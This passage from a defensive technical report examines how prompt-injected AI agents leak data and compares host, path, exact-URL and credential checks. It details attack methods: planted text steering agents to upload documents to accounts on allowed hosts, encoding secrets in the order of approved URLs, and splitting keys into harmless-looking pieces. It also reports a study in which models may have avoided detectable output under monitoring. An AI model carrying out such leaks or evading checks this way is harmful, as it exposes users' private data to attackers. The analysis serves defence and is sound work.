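A sample of twelve volunteers, most of them in Germany, is too small to show how common any of these reasons is. Half of the volunteers had taught themselves web security, while Anthropic and Google employ specialists, so bad guides are a weaker explanation for vendors' default lists than for the lists their customers write.

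### Whether vendors accept the risk

The vendors may have understood the danger and released the products anyway, because an agent with no network access is much less useful. Some evidence supports this view. The help page for Claude's chat product warned that planted text could trick Claude into sending data to malicious third parties. Google listed data theft through Antigravity's browser agent as a known issue in its reward programme, so researchers could not claim a reward for reporting it, though Google was working on a fix. AWS deliberately let the sandbox it sells for agents' code reach its S3 storage.

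Anthropic's engineers also make the general argument openly. They write that so much is now lost by not using capable agents that the balance "tips heavily toward adoption", provided that the products can be made safe. The company evidently does weigh usefulness against harm, since it says in the same post that it held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 over the risk of too much damage.

But some vendors seem not to have noticed the risk, so they couldn't have knowingly accepted it. Anthropic's engineers say they had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and the warning on the help page was about network access in general. Usefulness also can't explain every allowlist entry. Salesforce gained nothing from an expired domain, and few users of a coding tool would have missed webhook.site. When researchers demonstrated specific leaks, Superhuman and GitHub gave up working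 features to stop them, which suggests that neither had thought those features were worth the risk.

The view that vendors knowingly accept the risk is more convincing for the months after a disclosure. Anthropic knew from the end of October 2025 how data could leave its chat product through its API, and it kept the route open into May 2026. It may have decided that the feature was worth the risk, but a backlog of repairs or a difficult fix could also explain the delay. Anthropic has not published an account of the decision.

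If Anthropic did accept the risk, it was relying on a weak safeguard. The help page recommended that users "monitor Claude" and stop it if it used data unexpectedly. But Claude Code's users approve nearly every prompt they see, and an upload that needs no approval is even easier to miss. Cowork's users were in a worse position. InfoQ reports that Anthropic gave Cowork a stronger sandbox because its users were less likely to be able to judge shell commands.

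The users hadn't accepted the same risk as the vendor. The vendor called the chat product's default setting "Package managers only" and described it as a balance between functionality and security. Users who chose it could reasonably think they were trusting only a few package repositories. They couldn't tell from the name that the setting also allowed uploads to any Anthropic customer's account.

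## What host lists still stop and what finer checks add

A host allowlist still stops the simplest theft, in which an agent sends data straight to a server that the attacker owns. To steal documents through Harbour's agent, the attacker must instead find out which services Harbour allows and have an account, a form or some other way to collect data on one of them. This requirement shuts out few attackers for good. Finding an allowed service is fairly easy if Harbour has kept a vendor's default list, because vendors publish those. It is harder if Harbour wrote its own list, although planted text could make the agent try several popular services in turn.

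### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

A host list works even when an attacker has completely fooled the model. In Anthropic's 25-run exercise with an employee's cloud credentials, Claude made 24 uploads, and Anthropic's engineers note that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A proxy that refused unlisted hosts would have blocked all 24 uploads, but it would not have stopped an attacker who named an account on a listed service instead.

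The prompt was still dangerous after the exercise. The team shared it in Anthropic's internal Slack, where somebody pointed out that some of the company's own agents read Slack. The team then added a distinctive string to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

Model-based defences only reduce the odds of a leak. For example, the reviewing model in Claude Code's auto mode misses about 17% of "overeager" actions. A proxy refuses an unlisted hostname every time, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating the attempt.

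Researchers at eBay compared the two kinds of defence in *Silent Egress*. They asked a small language model to summarise a web page containing planted text, which told the model to send a secret key to the attacker's server. They ran the attack 30 times against each defence:

| Defence | Runs in which the model tried to send the key | Runs in which the key got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 30 |
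| An instruction never to obey web pages | 20 | 20 |
| Tags marking the page as untrusted | 30 | 30 |
| Both the instruction and the tags | 17 | 17 |
| A host allowlist | 30 | 0 |

The allowlist got a perfect result because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that no sensible list would include. They acknowledge that a real attacker could use an open redirect or a compromised site on the list, but they don't mention accounts on listed services. The results for the other defences probably overstate the danger with current models, which resist planted text much better. The allowlist would have blocked the same requests from any model.

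The study also suggests that watching the agent is a poor substitute. In the main experiment, the agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, and 95% of the successful attacks left no sign in the answer the user saw.

The researchers also tested filters that look for secrets in outgoing requests. No data got out, but the model tried to send the key in only 7 of 30 runs with a keyword filter and in none with a filter for random-looking text. The filters act after the model makes its request, so they should not have changed how often it tried. The researchers suggest that the model avoids random-looking text under such monitoring, but they give no evidence that it knew about the filter. An attacker can also have the agent send a key in four-character pieces that each look harmless. A host list blocks any piece sent to an unlisted server.

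### When a host list is enough

Harbour's condition, that every listed host delivers data only to trusted parties, is realistic for some agents. An agent that prepares payslips might need only Harbour's file server and payroll server. An agent that writes software could use Harbour's own code server and Harbour's copies of the packages it needs.

Checking who can receive data through each host is manageable when the allowlist contains only a few machines run by Harbour or a close supplier. An agent limited to those machines can't reach public code hosts, web search or most online services, so a list this short suits narrow jobs better than general assistants.

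### Approving a script instead of its host

Web developers have had an alternative to host lists for years. Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended that websites approve individual scripts with a nonce, which works as follows:

1. Each time somebody requests a page, the server generates a new random value.
2. The server puts this value in the page's CSP and in the tag of every script that the developer wants to run.
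3. The browser runs a script only if the value in its tag matches the one in the policy.

An attacker who inserts a script tag into the page can't guess the nonce, so the browser ignores the tag, even if it points to a JSONP endpoint on a host that the page uses for other scripts. The developer can still load a script from that host by adding the nonce to its tag.

When an approved script loads further scripts, as many libraries do, a browser relying on nonces alone would block them, because the approved script doesn't know the nonce. Weichselbaum and colleagues therefore proposed a keyword, `'strict-dynamic'`, which extends an approved script's permission to the scripts it adds. The browser then ignores the host list for scripts. It still blocks a script tag that an attacker has written into the page, because no approved script added it.

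Google tried both approaches on Google Maps Activities, an application with four million monthly users. In February 2015 the developers gave it a policy that combined a nonce with a host list, then had to make five major changes to the policy that year. The list grew to 15 long paths, at least one of which led to a JSONP endpoint that made the policy ineffective. The scripts already had nonces, so the developers could switch to `'strict-dynamic'` without rewriting the application. They had not needed to change the policy again by the time the researchers published their study.

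A host list can still block some attacks that `'strict-dynamic'` lets through. If an attacker can influence the address from which an approved script loads another script, `'strict-dynamic'` lets the browser accept that second script from any host. A website can get both protections by sending two separate policies, since the browser then requires each script to satisfy both. If the nonce and the host list are in a single policy, a script needs to satisfy only one of them. The same applies to agents, so Harbour gains from adding a finer check to a host list only if each request has to pass both.

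Nonces have spread slowly. In 2016, 0.92% of script rules used them. HTTP Archive put the share at about 20% in 2025, with `'strict-dynamic'` in about 10%. In June 2026, Report URI found nonces in 24.7% of all policies but `'strict-dynamic'` in only 1.6%. Report URI's figure for nonces should have been lower than HTTP Archive's because it counts all policies, including those without script rules. The two organisations scan different sets of sites, which may explain why it was higher. Sites with nonces make up only 5% of all sites that responded to Report URI's scan.

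Some of these sites also use nonces incorrectly. Golinelli, Bonomi and Crispo (2023), in *The Nonce-nce of Web Security*, examined 50,000 popular sites and found 2,271 that used nonces. They requested each page twice, and 598 of the sites (26%) sent the same value both times. If a site gives every visitor the same value, an attacker can learn it by opening the page. Some repeated values are harmless because a cache had stored the whole page, and the stored copy wouldn't contain the attacker's script.

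Nonces can't be applied directly to agents. A nonce works because an attacker who doesn't know its value can't mark a script as approved. An attacker who plants text for an agent to read doesn't need the value, because the agent makes the request and would attach the nonce itself. A credential check, such as the one in Cowork's proxy, can establish whose account a request belongs to but not whether the user wanted the request.

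The eBay researchers suggest tracking where the contents of a request came from. The system would label text from web pages as untrusted, and any request influenced by that text would inherit the label. The system could then block a labeled request or ask the user. The researchers have not built this, and it may be difficult, because any word a language model reads can influence anything it writes.

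### Approving one complete address

OpenAI's link check, called Safe Url, approves complete addresses instead of hosts. A crawler with no access to users' conversations explores the public web, as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. Before ChatGPT automatically fetches an address, the check looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it is there, ChatGPT fetches the page. Otherwise, according to OpenAI, the agent has to try a different site or the user sees a warning. As Rehberger understands it, ChatGPT also accepts any address the user has typed into the chat.

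A URL that was public before the conversation is unlikely to contain anything private from it. The Superhuman leak needed a form URL containing email text, and the Bard leak needed an image URL containing words from the conversation. No independent crawler would have recorded either URL, so an exact-URL check should have blocked both, even though Google ran the hosts. The check can also allow ordinary pages on hosts nobody has reviewed, so there is no host list to maintain.

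OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that Safe Url also covers Atlas, its web browser, and Deep Research, a feature that reads many sources to write a report. OpenAI reports that the model refuses to send the data in most of the attacks it knows of, so the check is needed only for the rest. The warning can show the user what information the request would send.

The guarantee covers only data in the addresses the agent fetches. It wouldn't cover the upload from Claude's chat product, which put the document in the body of a request. Every customer uploads files to the same publicly documented address, so checking that address wouldn't show who receives the file.

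### How much approved addresses can carry

An exact-URL check still allows the method Tenable used with Bing's tracking links, in which the order of ready-made addresses spells out a secret. OpenAI's paper *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents* discusses this method, according to Embrace The Red. Rehberger points out that anyone with a larger website or blog probably already has 36 pages in the index, enough for one per letter and digit.

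If the agent can choose among N approved addresses, each fetch conveys at most log₂ N bits. A secret of m letters and digits, with 36 possibilities for each character, contains m × log₂ 36 bits if it is random. The number of fetches needed is therefore:

**m × log₂ 36 ÷ log₂ N, rounded up**

A 16-character secret contains about 82.7 bits.

| Approved addresses (N) | Bits per fetch | Fetches for a 16-character secret |
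|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 83 |
| 36 | 5.17 | 16 |
| 1,296 | 10.34 | 8 |
| 4,096 | 12 | 7 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.93 | 5 |

An agent might well make seven fetches to answer an ordinary question. Using thousands of addresses is harder for the attacker because the agent has to convert the secret correctly, but Rehberger thinks planted text could teach a model the conversion. Some secrets need only one fetch. If Harbour were planning to buy one of 4,096 companies that the attacker had numbered, the address fetched could reveal which one.

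A later attack on ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, used the same method. The security firm Radware (2026) announced it in January 2026. OpenAI had already restricted ChatGPT to opening addresses exactly as it received them. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* explains that the attack got around this rule by using a set of ready-made addresses to leak data one character at a time.

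Anthropic's rule for the page-fetching tool in Claude's chat product had a different gap. The tool could visit addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. According to Willison (2026), a researcher found that it could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. An attacker's site could therefore offer new links on every page, and the links the agent chose to follow would reveal the data. The attacker didn't need to get those pages into a search index first.

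### Limits on repeat visits and on the number of fetches

Rehberger proposes two ways to make this harder. The agent's system could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes and reuse it if the agent requests the page again, or it could refuse to visit the same address twice in a session. Either would defeat the simplest version of the method, which needs to revisit a page whenever a character repeats in the secret, as happens in about 98% of random 16-character secrets.

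A rule against repeat visits would barely slow a more careful attacker. Without repeats, n fetches from N addresses can express N! ÷ (N − n)! different messages instead of Nⁿ. With 36 addresses, sending the 16-character secret would take 18 fetches instead of 16. An attacker with 576 indexed pages could assign a different page to each of the 36 possible characters in each of the 16 positions. The agent would then need only 16 fetches, with no repeats, and they could arrive in any order. The rule also does nothing against a site that creates new links on every page, as in the attack on Claude.

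A limit on the total number of fetches is easier to reason about. An agent that can make only five fetches can reveal at most five characters of a random secret if it has 36 addresses to choose from, or 11 if it has 4,096. *Web fetch tool*, Anthropic's API documentation for page fetching, describes a setting for such a limit, but there is no default. A low limit would make the agent much less useful for research, and an attacker might collect the rest of the secret in a later conversation.

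### Browsing without live requests

These leaks work only if the attacker can observe the agent's requests. In February 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that prevents this for web browsing. With it on, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Planted text can still influence which pages ChatGPT reads, but the attacker's server receives nothing that would reveal the choice.

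The setting limits or disables several ChatGPT features. According to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis and may not show images from the web. Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself, don't work. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data, not for everyone. The setting doesn't change network access in Codex, where a host list may still be the main limit.

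### Private data in the user's own account

Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off every connected app in a company's workspace, because some work depends on them. OpenAI asks administrators to consider who could see the result of each action. It advises against letting the agent write to an app, even a trusted one, unless administrators can confirm that the result is "hidden from a malicious actor".

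This advice addresses a leak that most request checks miss. Suppose planted text makes Harbour's agent copy a client's bank details into a folder that Harbour shares with an outside contractor. The agent uses an allowed host, Harbour's own credential and a path it writes to every day. Nothing in the request shows that an outsider can open the folder, because that information is in the storage service's sharing settings. Somebody could also share a private folder a month after the agent writes to it.

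The recipients W(q) depend partly on settings outside the request q, so a proxy that reads every part of q could still allow a leak. Harbour could have the proxy look up the sharing settings before each write, but those settings might change afterwards.

A more practical approach is to limit what the agent's credential can do. Harbour could give the agent read-only access where it doesn't need to write, and otherwise let it write only to folders that Harbour keeps private. The credential also shouldn't be able to change who can see those folders. The service then enforces these limits on every request the agent makes, as long as the agent can't use another credential.

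### The four checks compared

A path check suits services whose web addresses identify the customer or project. Anthropic's page-fetching tool for developers, for example, accepts allowlist entries with paths, such as example.com/blog. A credential check suits services where the key determines the account. An exact-URL check suits browsing, where nobody can list all the useful hosts in advance. An agent that makes several kinds of request may need a different check for each.

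| Check | What it must read | What it stops | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The host's name, which a proxy can get without decrypting traffic | Data going directly to an unlisted server | Strangers' accounts, forms and public pages on listed hosts; server-side fetch; places in the user's own account that outsiders can read | Blocked tasks, and regular review of the list |
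| Path | The full address, which a proxy can read only by decrypting traffic | Requests to strangers' projects, forms or storage, if the path identifies them | Recipients named in a header or the body; outsiders with access to a permitted path, such as a shared folder or a public project | A separate rule for each service; programs that fail when a proxy decrypts their traffic |
| Exact URL | The full address, plus an index of public addresses | Private data written into the address of a page or image, on any host | Data in the body of a request, including writes to places in the user's own account that outsiders can read; the choice and order of approved addresses | Running a crawler; warnings about new or private pages |
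| Credential | The credential, which a proxy can read only by decrypting traffic, plus a record of which ones are valid | Uploads to a stranger's account with the stranger's key | Services that need no credential; recipients named elsewhere in the request; places in the user's own account that outsiders can read | Decrypting traffic; keeping track of valid credentials for each service |
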